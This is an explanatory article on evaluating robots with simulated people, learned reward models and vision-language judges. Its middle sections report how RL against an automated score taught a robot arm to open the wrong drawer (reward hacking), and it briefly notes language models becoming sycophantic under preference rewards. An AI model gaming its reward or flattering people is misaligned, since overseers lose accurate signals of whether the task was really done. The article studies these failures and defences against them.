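Adding some variety to the simulated visitors might not be enough. If the simulator included five who want help but avoid eye contact, approaching would still earn (5 − 10)/15 on average, or about −0.33, so the robot would keep waiting. The developer needs to know roughly how common such people are and cannot learn this from the simulator.

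### Language models as stand-in participants

A language model could play the visitor who avoids eye contact, but only if somebody thought to request such a visitor. It could also fill in a questionnaire afterwards as if it had met the robot. The results from the home robot and the cooking game don't show how much to trust such answers, because the simulated people there were built from recordings or trained with RL.

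Real and simulated visitors can give the same average rating even when their individual ratings differ. Suppose ten real visitors rate their comfort from 1 to 7. Eight give a 6, and two whom the robot frightened give a 1. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. If a language model plays ten visitors and gives a 5 each time, the average is also 5, but the standard deviation is 0 and no low rating shows that the robot frightened anyone. A useful comparison therefore also includes the spread and the share of very low ratings, preferably for each group of visitors.

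Running the model a thousand times would still leave out the frightened visitors. It would narrow the margin of error around the model's average, so the result would look more certain without being any closer to real people's answers. Describing a different character in each run may widen the spread of answers, but the developer still chooses the mix of characters.

Language models are safer to use for finding faults in the robot. If it fails when a simulated visitor changes her mind halfway through a request, a developer can check the fault and fix it before anyone visits. Coping with every simulated visitor is a much weaker test than coping with real ones, who may do things that none of the simulated visitors did.

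### Checking the simulator against people

Developers usually start by checking whether the simulator predicts a person's next move. The home robot's simulated user did this with an overall accuracy of 70.85%. If errors were independent, it would get six moves in a row right only about 13% of the time (0.7085⁶). As with recorded gaze, a move that differs from the person's is not always a mistake, so developers have to compare whole interactions as well as single moves.

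*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared people with models fitted to people in the cooking game, measuring the share of soups each player delivered and the share of onions each put in the pot. The models did not cover the full range of human play, so tests against them are incomplete, according to the paper. For a reception robot, a developer could compare how long real and simulated visitors hesitate, how many look at the robot and how many walk away.

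The new data should come from people who did not help build the simulator and who interact with the current robot. Recordings of nursing students contain few reactions to a helper who asks the same question three times. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new games between people and the latest version of the software, then retraining the human model on them, so people would still have to take part from time to time.

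The number of people needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a share q of visitors shows it, a random sample of n visitors misses all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 30 people who avoided eye contact made up 3% of the visitors in the example. A study with 12 participants would miss such people 69% of the time, and a study would need 99 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one. The formula holds only if everyone is equally likely to take part. People who avoid a robot's gaze may well avoid robot experiments too, so at least some of the new data has to come from ordinary visitors in the lobby.

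## What happens when a robot is trained on an automated score?

A simulated visitor can respond to the robot, but something still has to score the exchange. For their home robot, Mehri Shervedani and colleagues wrote a list of points gained and lost by hand. Developers have to write a new list for each task, and it can include only what software can measure. A reward model replaces the list with a learned model that scores an execution (one complete attempt at a task), usually from video and a written instruction. The same reward model can score a robot that opens drawers and one that puts away toys.

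The best evidence on how such scores affect training comes from robot arms that handle objects. Researchers can check whether a drawer is open, for example, so they can compare the score with what happened.

### How to make a reward model

A reward model has to learn from failures as well as successes, but recorded failures are scarce. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) therefore turned some of these demonstrations into examples of failure.

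One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot should get a full score if that was the instruction. If the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, the same video shows partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper. If the instruction was to clean the pot, it shows no progress. The other method cuts the video short under the original instruction, so that the robot seems to stop halfway. Language models wrote the new instructions, and a vision-language model removed examples whose score did not fit the video. Lee and colleagues also added RoboArena recordings of real failures, for which human evaluators had scored the robots' progress.

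Every example has a progress score from 1 to 5. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal has changed by the end of the video, a 3 means good progress but with a major requirement violated, and a 5 means that the robot has met every requirement. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after finding in simulation that robots learned faster from a trained model's progress scores than from a trained model's verdicts of "success" or "failure".

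They then trained two versions of an existing vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on 45,072 examples. They tested both on 2,831 further examples with instructions that had not appeared in training and scores that people had checked. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. If the correct scores for three videos are 5, 3 and 1 and the model gives 4, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the mean absolute error is 1.

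The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, came second with 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906. Without the invented failures, the error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Even the best model was unreliable on some robots, with an error of 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

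### From the score to the robot

Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel and to pull out a drawer. The arm started with a policy that rarely succeeded at either task, and practised each for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts. After each attempt, it received a reward from a person, RoboReward or Gemini. The researchers then counted successes in 20 trials per task.

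| Source of the reward | Error on the test videos | Success with the toy | Success with the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |

The automated score replaced part of the person's teaching, and worked better on one task than on the other. The gap on the drawer task was two trials out of 20, which could easily be luck. On the toy task, it was five trials.

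The more accurate reward model also produced the better robot, and Lee and colleagues argue that this holds generally. In simulation, they took snapshots of a reward model at different stages of its training and measured the accuracy of each on stored videos. They also trained robots on three tasks with each snapshot as the reward. The correlation between accuracy and the robot's final performance was 0.83, and they conclude that accuracy on stored videos effectively predicts how well training will go. If so, a developer could pick a reward model from a ranking without running a robot.

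The correlation is good evidence that a poor reward model trains a poor robot. It is weaker evidence for choosing between two good reward models, because the snapshots ranged from an untrained model to a finished one. An average error also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Suppose one reward model is off by one point on every fifth video, while another gives a 5 instead of a 1 on every twentieth. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.2, but only the second gives full marks to complete failures, and RL may then make those failures more common.

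### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a mistake of this kind. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already slightly open. If the arm failed and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the researchers counted a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. The simulator recorded every drawer's position, so the researchers did not need the reward model to know what had happened.

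The reward came from Robometer, which *Data-efficient Robot Learning using Natural Human Guidance* (Liang, 2026) presents as a general-purpose reward model. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by another group, reports that Robometer was trained on more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, including failures. For each attempt, Robometer received eight video frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The reward was its estimate of the probability of success at the last frame.

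Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy five times with Robometer and, for comparison, five times with a reward that the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer was actually open. Each run took 5,040 attempts. They later tested three policies from each group on a real arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training, and ran 120 trials per group. They also made three simulated runs with RoboReward.

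| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong object, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |

In simulation, Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. A developer who plotted only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. On the real arm, wrong-object failures nearly tripled and outnumbered successes.

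All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures, as did three more that the researchers added later, so the result does not depend on a single run. The task, starting policy and training method were the same in both groups, so the difference must come from the reward. Training with RoboReward, the most accurate model on its own benchmark, also increased wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and drawer layout, and compared results on identical test attempts before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had achieved little before training became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training therefore mostly taught the robot to open drawers, rather than making it forget how to open the right one, but Robometer's score did little to guide its choice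 of drawer.

### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training, Robometer separated the starting policy's successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.850. Its AUROC was only 0.539, hardly better than guessing, when the comparison included only successes and wrong-object failures.

Both figures can be true because most failures were of another kind. The starting policy's 512 test attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, in which the arm mostly made little progress. These other failures are easy to recognise, and the AUROC between them and the successes was 0.914. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

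(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

The wrong-object failures make up only 17% of all failures, so they have little influence on the overall AUROC. Even if every one of them had scored higher than every success, it would still have been about 0.76. Across all attempts in the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes (AUROC 0.372) and accounted for 13 of the 16 highest scores, but the overall AUROC was still 0.813.

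To find out what Robometer's scores had failed to reflect, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the scores of all the drawer videos fell almost to zero. When it was "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored 0.747 on average, higher than the 0.602 for those that had opened the top one. Robometer's scores evidently depend on whether the task is to open a drawer, but not on which drawer. RoboReward's scores had the same problem.

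Other reward models have similar weaknesses. In their survey, Liang and colleagues tested 27 models and systems on 1,117 videos of real robots. General-purpose vision-language models often detected when a robot dropped something, but they flagged misplaced objects only slightly more often than they raised false alarms. Models built for robotics did somewhat better but still missed at least half of the misplaced objects. Unlike a dropped object, a misplaced one looks like progress unless the model compares its location with the instruction.

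### Which behaviours training makes more common

A wrong-object failure can become more common even if it scores no higher than a success. Luo and colleagues explain why, using a standard result about RL with a penalty on large changes to the policy.

Suppose an execution can end in several ways. Outcome i has probability qᵢ before training and pᵢ afterwards, and earns the reward rᵢ. Training looks for the new probabilities that maximise

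Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the size of the penalty for this change, so a small β lets training change the policy a lot.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must bring no gain. This requires rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) to have the same value for every outcome. Solving for pᵢ gives

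pᵢ = qᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of qⱼ × exp(rⱼ/β) over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

An outcome becomes more common if exp(rᵢ/β) is greater than Z, the average of exp(r/β) before training. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common if its reward is higher than the average reward. It therefore doesn't need a high reward to become more common on the drawer task, where most executions are failures in which the arm achieved little.

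The drawer scores give a simplified example if we assign the same score to every execution with the same outcome. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and other failures about 0.18. The average over all executions was 0.32 because other failures were common. With β = 1, the three values of exp(r/β) are 1.90, 1.84 and 1.20. Multiplying each by its old probability gives 0.326, 0.259 and 0.822, and dividing these products by their sum, 1.408, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows what happens when training changes the policy more strongly.

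| Outcome | Score | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 23% | 30% | 61% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 18% | 23% | 37% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 58% | 47% | 2% |

Although successes score highest in every column, wrong-object failures become more common until they have replaced nearly all the other failures. With these scores, they would start to decline only once the average reward rose above 0.61. A robot that succeeded in 90% of its attempts, with its failures split evenly between the two kinds, would average about 0.62. The problem is therefore worst for robots that still fail often, which are the ones developers most want to train with an automated score.

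Real scores vary within each outcome. When Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the 512 individual scores, choosing β to match the rise in reward that training had achieved, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across all eight Robometer runs, the actual rises averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures. It can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while real training can also produce new ones.

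The variation matters most when training strongly optimizes the policy for the score, because the highest-scoring attempts then mostly determine what the policy learns. If those attempts are wrong-object failures, success eventually falls. This happened in a smaller experiment where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that the policy used to generate its movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

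### What competes with what

Comparing a failure with the average of all executions works on the drawer task because an attempt that opens the wrong drawer can replace almost any other attempt. This was not true of Luo and colleagues' second task, in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube close by as a decoy. The starting policy usually chose a cube by position rather than colour, so when the researchers swapped the cubes, it tended to stack whichever cube was now in the position it usually chose. With a policy like this, stacking the wrong cube directly replaces stacking the right one.

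Robometer's scores also depended on the cubes' positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions scored higher, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. With the decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the rate of wrong stacks would increase, and it rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52. The researchers predicted no increase in wrong stacks, and these disappeared while success rose above 80%.

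In this second arrangement, the average over all executions was 0.34. The wrong stacks scored 0.52, so a developer who compared them with that average would have expected them to increase. To apply the rule correctly, somebody has to watch the starting policy and work out which behaviours replace one another, which is fairly easy with two cubes but harder with a robot that can do many things. The researchers fixed their successful predictions in advance, which makes them stronger evidence, but the researchers also knew well how the policy usually behaved.

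### Checking the score before training

Because the rule needs only the starting policy, developers can use it before training. They record one set of the policy's executions and label each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. Then they score the videos with the reward model and compare the average score of each group. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other executions, training will probably make them more common.

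Luo and colleagues ran this check in nine studies that varied in task, starting policy and reward. In all nine, it correctly predicted whether the reward would cause more wrong-object failures than training on a correct measurement of the task would. The researchers made seven of these predictions before training. Videos from the real arm also indicated that the reward would cause more of these failures. The starting policy's wrong-object failures scored 0.59, compared with 0.34 for its successes and an average of 0.10 for all its trials.

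The check needed between 120 and 512 labelled executions, while a single training run has 5,040. In simulation, software can do the labelling. On a real robot, a person can do it by watching the videos. This still takes human work, but less of it, because the person judges one batch in advance and the reward model scores the thousands of attempts that follow.

Like a small study with visitors, this batch can miss rare behaviour. A failure that occurs in one execution in 200 would be missing from a batch of 120 more often than not, and training could still make it common if it scored well. To notice such a failure, the developer must also have a category for it. Someone who sorted the drawer videos only into successes and failures would have found that the successes scored much higher, and would have gone ahead.

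During training, developers therefore need to keep measuring the robot's behavior independently of the reward. Luo and colleagues recommend doing this in addition to the check. For a robot on a real table, this means a person still labels attempts occasionally.

### Repairing the reward

When the check gives a warning, training more gently does not help much. With the second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training. By the end, success was 8.4 points above its starting level and wrong-object failures were 3.8 points above theirs. Stopping early would have prevented some wrong-object failures, but also most of the improvement in success.

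Luo and colleagues instead removed the credit the robot earned for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, their software returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place, re-rendered the video frames, and gave them to Robometer. If the arm had opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames showed an arm in front of a drawer that had hardly moved. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

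Training on the repaired reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measurement. On the real arm, the wrong-object failure rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer reward. In the cube arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, training on the repaired reward eliminated them. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

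A simpler repair, a rule against side effects, made the robot less successful at its task. The researchers gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer, so they earned no reward, and training reduced the successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs no human labels, but it requires a simulator that records every object's position and can move each object separately. Without such a simulator, developers can train a small program to recognise successes in one task. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts at a drawer task. Using it as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. However, each new task needs its own labels, which a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

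All this evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and one task on a real arm. The starting policies were also weak, and every drawer policy in the table succeeded in less than a third of its attempts. The experiments show that the problem can occur with two leading reward models, but not how often it occurs across the tasks developers use them for.

### How this fits the theory of reward hacking

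Reward hacking means raising the measured score through behaviour that the score's designers did not want. It requires no intention to cheat, because the formula contains only probabilities and scores. The arm opened the wrong drawer more often because those attempts had scored higher than most others.

The problem predates robot reward models. Luo and colleagues trace it to work such as the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. In the best-known pattern, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in language models in 2023, the measured score keeps rising while a more trustworthy measure of quality begins to fall. A developer can watch for this by tracking the trustworthy measure and stopping training when it begins to fall. On the drawer task, that measure would have been the success rate, which never began to fall. The 24-pattern experiment shows that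 the same formula can also make the trustworthy measure fall while the score rises.

Shapira and colleagues (2026) had already used the formula and the same condition to explain why language models become more sycophantic when people's preferences serve as the reward, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. If flattering answers score higher than the average answer, training produces more of them, even if honest answers score just as well.

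There is also a theoretical reason to be careful with the correlation of 0.83. A 2025 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues shows that training on a learned reward with low error can still produce a bad policy. The error is averaged over the executions in the test, but training changes which executions occur. As wrong-object failures become more common, more of the robot's practice consists of cases that the reward model scores inaccurately.

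The two sets of results are compatible. Lee and colleagues measured how much success improved, and RoboReward also raised success in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues did not report whether their arm also learned to handle the wrong things. A score can also be good enough for one purpose and too poor for another. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, a reward model needs to be more accurate when training puts more pressure on it. RoboReward was among the best models at picking completed executions out of a collection, but one of the worst at detecting when a robot had undone its own progress. A developer who uses it to sort recordings relies only on its ranking of existing executions, whereas RL produces thousands of new ones and favours those that score highest, whether or not those scores are accurate.

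Some researchers hope to improve the scores by adding other kinds of judgment. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained only to rate progress can get high marks through misleading cues, because nobody tests whether it understands the scene. They added questions about the video and direct comparisons between two attempts. In about 20% of the compared pairs in their training data, the attempt that won the comparison had the lower score. They changed the scores to agree with the comparisons, which matched human judgments better.

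This removes contradictions from the training data, but consistent judgments can still be wrong. For example, a model could give the wrong drawer a high score and also prefer it in a direct comparison. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on more examples of the right action with the wrong object. RoboReward's invented failures are similar, but they change the instruction rather than what the robot does.

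### From drawers to visitors

None of these experiments involved a robot that interacts with people, so applying them to social robots is an inference, though the formula is not specific to drawers. Suppose a reward model scores the reception robot's behaviour from video. In 20% of cases, the robot approaches somebody who wants help, and the average score is 0.8. In 10%, it interrupts a woman on the phone, which looks much the same from across the lobby and scores 0.7. In the other 70%, it hesitates near the desk and scores 0.2. Both kinds of approach score above the overall average of 0.37, so both should become more common. With β = 1, helpful approaches would rise from 20% to 30% and interruptions from 10% to 13%. The developer would see the robot helping more people and might not notice the extra interruptions.

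The accuracy figures could mislead in the same way. A reward model that easily detects a robot dithering by the desk can have a high AUROC and still fail to distinguish a welcome approach from an unwelcome one. Developers should calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of failure they care about, especially the kinds that resemble success.

The check before training would also be practical. Schiffmann and colleagues labelled 201 museum visits to train their greeting robot, and the check required between 120 and 512 executions. But people may disagree about whether a robot interrupted, whereas anyone can measure a drawer's position, so the developers would need several people to label the videos and would have to decide what to do when their labels differ. They would also need new recordings as the robot's behaviour changed, as with a simulated user.

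Reward models also receive less information than a person in the lobby would. Robometer gets eight still frames and no sound, so its input could show an open drawer but would leave out an impatient reply. None of the 27 models and systems in the survey could flag when the camera had missed the decisive evidence, and many reported progress even when the view showed nothing of the task. Such a model would probably score a greeting even if the visitor had her back to the camera.

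The repair is the hardest part to transfer. In a simulated lobby, software could remove the woman on the phone from the video and score the rest, so that the robot earned no credit for approaching her. This was enough on the drawer task because opening the wrong drawer only wastes an attempt. But interrupting the woman bothers her, so a robot that does it should score lower than one that stays at the desk, and removing her from the video would also remove the evidence that she was bothered. The reward would need a separate penalty for interruptions, and a person or a program would have to recognise them. Developers could use another AI model for this or measure the visitor's reaction, but RL could then teach the robot to exploit errors in that score too.

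## Can an AI model judge whether a robot behaves appropriately?

Anyone can check afterwards whether a robot opened a drawer, but if it interrupts a woman's phone call, nothing is left to inspect once she has hung up and the robot has returned to its desk. Whether the robot's action counts as an interruption also depends on the woman, the place and local custom. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026), a review, points out that personal space, polite behaviour and the side on which people pass each other all vary with context and culture. A robot trained on data from one city may therefore learn habits specific to that city.

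Vision-language models are trained on huge numbers of texts and images that show how people behave, so they might recognise when a robot approaches someone rudely, even without a hand-written rule against it. Researchers have tried using them to evaluate what a robot has done and to suggest what it should do next.

### A robot that criticises its own gestures

Lim, Yoon and Park (2026), in *The Robot's Inner Critic*, used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to invent a robot's gestures and to criticise them. The developer supplies a file describing the robot's body and a sentence about the situation, for example that somebody is waving hello. Everything else happens in a simulator, before the robot meets anyone.

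GPT-4o first reads the file to find which joints can move and how far. The simulator then produces pictures of the robot with each joint in different positions, because language models are bad at working out from numbers where an arm will end up. GPT-4o uses this information to plan a response in timed steps that suit the robot's body. A robot that cannot smile might turn its torso towards the person, raise an arm and wave with its wrist. GPT-4o then converts each step into joint angles.

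The simulator performs the gesture and saves still images, including close-ups. For a wave, it captures the moments when the hand changes direction. GPT-4o, now acting as the critic, uses the images and the description of the situation to judge whether the gesture is appropriate, humanlike and complete. If it finds a problem, such as a wrist that doesn't move, it identifies the earliest faulty step and proposes adding, removing or changing a joint movement.

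The software then tries three angles for that joint, two in the direction the critic suggested and one in the opposite direction. The critic scores each from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or more ends the search. Otherwise, the software draws three new angles at random around the best one so far, searching more widely if that angle scored below 5. For the humanoid Unitree G1, the standard deviation of these draws is about 52° when the best score is below 5 and about 14° when it is higher. Once the software has repaired the step, the critic examines the whole gesture again, and the cycle repeats until the critic finds no problems.

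### What people thought of the gestures

Lim and colleagues tested the system on simulated versions of five robots. Everyday Robot, Stretch 3 and TIAGo have wheels and at least one arm, Open Mini Duck looks like a duck, and the G1 is a humanoid. Each robot faced four situations, ranging from a simple greeting to one in which a person's hope turns into disappointment. Three systems produced a gesture for each situation: the full system, the same system without the critic, and a modified version of GenEM, an earlier method based on a language model.

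Fifty people watched the videos online, each rating three of the robots. They judged how easy the behaviour was to understand, how well it suited the situation and how much they liked it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.40 for GenEM, 3.79 for the system without the critic and 4.50 for the full system. The critic and its revisions therefore added 0.71 points.

The gain per round is unknown, because people rated only the first and final versions of the gestures. In a separate test of waving on the G1, the system needed 3.4 rounds on average. Dividing the 0.71-point gain by 3.4 gives about 0.2 points per round, but this assumes that the other gestures took as many rounds and that every round helped equally.

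People judged the finished gestures in this study, and their ratings confirmed that the revisions usually helped. But GPT-4o alone determined when a gesture was finished, and a developer who used the system without running a study would have only its assessment. The average rating of 4.50 is only half a point above the middle of the scale, so viewers can find a gesture mediocre even when GPT-4o identifies no more problems with it.

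In the waving test, the results depended heavily on what the critic could see. Ten human evaluators judged that the full system succeeded in an average of 4.6 out of five attempts, but only 2.6 without close-ups. Without them, the system stopped after an average of 4.4 of the ten rounds available, so the critic had evidently approved some waves that the evaluators did not accept. Even with close-ups, the critic sees only still images, so a frantic wave and a relaxed one could look the same to it.

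The full system also did worse than GenEM in some emotional scenes. When the duck faced a sad person, viewers rated the full system's response 3.9 and GenEM's 4.4. Lim and colleagues suggest that some people hope for comfort in such a situation while others would rather have a joke, and better close-ups would not resolve that difference.

### Turning advice into a path

Each round of criticism takes about two and a half minutes, which is acceptable for preparing gestures in advance but useless to a robot that is rolling towards somebody. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, therefore asked a VLM for a short piece of advice and left the driving to an ordinary path planner. The planner compares possible movements and chooses the one with the lowest total cost:

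C = α × C_goal + β × C_obstacle + γ × C_social

C_goal is lower for movements that bring the robot closer to its destination, and C_obstacle is higher for movements that risk a collision. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term.

The social term comes from the VLM. When a detector finds a person, a gesture or a door, the software sends GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, the camera image, the robot's current speed and direction, and some rules of etiquette. One rule tells the robot to pass people on the right, and a developer in a country where people keep left can change that word. The model must choose "left", "straight" or "right" and one of four instructions about speed. Software converts the answer into a recommended speed v_h and turning rate ω_h. A movement with speed v and turning rate ω then has the social cost

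C_social = a|v − v_h| + b|ω − ω_h|

where a and b are further weights. The more a movement differs from the advice, the more it costs.

Suppose the robot is driving straight ahead at 0.28 metres per second. The model recommends slowing down and moving right, which the software converts into 0.18 metres per second and a turning rate of −0.5. With all weights equal to 1, continuing straight at the same speed has a social cost of 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. A gentle right turn at 0.20 metres per second and a turning rate of −0.4 has a social cost of 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. If the goal costs are 0.1 for going straight and 0.3 for turning, the totals are 0.70 and 0.42, so the robot turns. But if a wall on the right adds 0.5 to the cost of turning, that total rises to 0.92 and the robot goes straight. The planner's ability to overrule the model matters because, as Song and colleagues warn, VLMs make mistakes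 and relying on them alone is not safe.

The tests used a small wheeled robot that met one person at a time, with 21 runs in each of four situations. Adding the social term to the planner cut the average collision rate from 26% to 7%, counting the times when a researcher had to step in. The success rate rose from 73% to 100%, but nearly all of this gain came from one situation, in which the person gestured for the robot to stop. Without the social term, the planner used only a laser scanner and never responded to the gesture.

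The method did less well in busier scenes. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system on a four-legged robot, using their own software for detecting people and running three trials per scene. When two people walked along talking and a third walked alone, the robot stopped and rotated in front of a pedestrian and did not reach its goal within 90 seconds. It had a perfect score for staying out of the space between the two talkers, so a developer who measured only that would have thought it considerate, but it spent an average of five seconds within 25 cm of somebody.

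### Slow and inconsistent advice

GPT-4V took two to three seconds to answer. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers roughly three to four metres in that time. According to Cai and colleagues, VLMs generally need between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds, while a robot among people has to update its movements about ten times a second or more. The controller can keep avoiding collisions between answers, but the social advice it uses may be 20 or 30 updates old. One lightweight model in their review produces about 1.5 answers per second, which is still several times too slow to control the robot directly.

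Cai and colleagues also describe weaknesses that faster models would not fix. VLMs can draw inconsistent conclusions, and a model given only the current image misses anything outside it, such as the rest of a long queue. A VLM can also reward the wrong behaviour if its instructions leave out part of what people want. Because norms differ between people, the review recommends that a robot's software represent its uncertainty about those norms instead of settling on one answer.

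### How much people disagree

*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement using 210 written situations that a companion robot might face at home. For each situation, a respondent chose the best of several possible behaviours, such as offering comfort, staying quietly nearby or going to recharge, and marked which of the others would be appropriate or inappropriate. The full list has 18 behaviours, but not all are possible in every situation.

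In one situation, the robot's battery is low and it has to be ready for a task in about 25 minutes. Of the 16 people who gave a valid first choice, 11 wanted it to recharge. Twelve of the 17 respondents thought quiet company would be appropriate, but only one put it first. A benchmark that recorded only the most common first choice would mark quiet company as wrong.

A hundred people responded to 40 situations each, giving 3,830 valid answers. Seven recent language models each responded to all 210 situations 16 times, with instructions to adopt a different personality each time, producing 23,520 responses. Xu and colleagues counted the models' responses as votes and compared the winning behaviour with the human answers.

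| How the behaviour was chosen | Same as the person's first choice | Person called it appropriate | Person called it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| Most popular in other situations | 15.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
| Vote by GPT-5.6 Sol's 16 personalities | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Vote by all seven models | 39.8% | 82.2% | 12.0% |

No single answer per situation could have achieved an agreement rate much higher than 41.0%. Picking the most popular human answer each time would have matched 49.1% of all human answers, or 51.5% on average if every situation counts equally.

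The models' answers varied less than people's. People chose an average of 4.96 different behaviours per situation, while the models' averages ranged from 2.07 to 3.50. Because a larger group naturally produces more variety, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of answers from people and from each model, between 11 and 16 per situation. People still averaged 4.68 different behaviours, and the models 2.06 to 3.46.

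They also measured entropy, which takes account of how evenly the answers are spread. It is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1 bit if the answers are split equally between two behaviours. With equal numbers of answers, human choices averaged 1.72 bits, about as much variety as three equally popular behaviours. The models' choices averaged between 0.62 and 1.32 bits. Instructing a model to adopt 16 personalities therefore did not produce the variety of 16 people, which is also a reason for caution when using models in place of human participants in a study.

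The respondents answered in Chinese and read descriptions without seeing a robot. Xu and colleagues, who all work for the company Xdream Robotics, also designed many of the situations to have several plausible answers, so disagreement may be less common in everyday life. The questionnaire repeated one situation for each respondent, and only 43 of 99 made the same first choice both times. Some may have been careless, but others may have had no fixed preference for a judge to predict.

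### Why agreement scores mislead

Suppose that 60% of visitors prefer the reception robot to greet them from a distance, while 40% want it to come closer. A judge that always recommends keeping a distance agrees with a randomly chosen visitor 60% of the time. Another judge varies its recommendation as people do, choosing distance 60% of the time and closeness 40%, without knowing what the particular visitor wants. It agrees with a visitor in

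0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

or 52% of cases. The second judge reproduces the range of human opinion exactly and gets the lower score.

This does not make the second judge a better guide for the robot, because it would pick the wrong greeting for 48% of visitors. But the first judge fails the same 40% every time, and those visitors might mostly be hard of hearing, or come from places where a greeting from across the room seems cold. A judge that could tell from someone's behaviour which greeting they preferred might agree with nearly everyone. Developers who want such a judge have to measure agreement separately for different groups of visitors, because the overall figure would be 60% whoever made up the other 40%.

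The example also complicates a common standard for automated judges. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, treats agreement between humans as the practical ceiling for automated scores on subjective tasks. Two randomly chosen visitors would agree with each other 52% of the time, but the judge that always recommends distance would agree with a visitor 60% of the time, exceeding the ceiling without using any information about the visitor. A developer could easily mistake that score for better social judgment than a person's.

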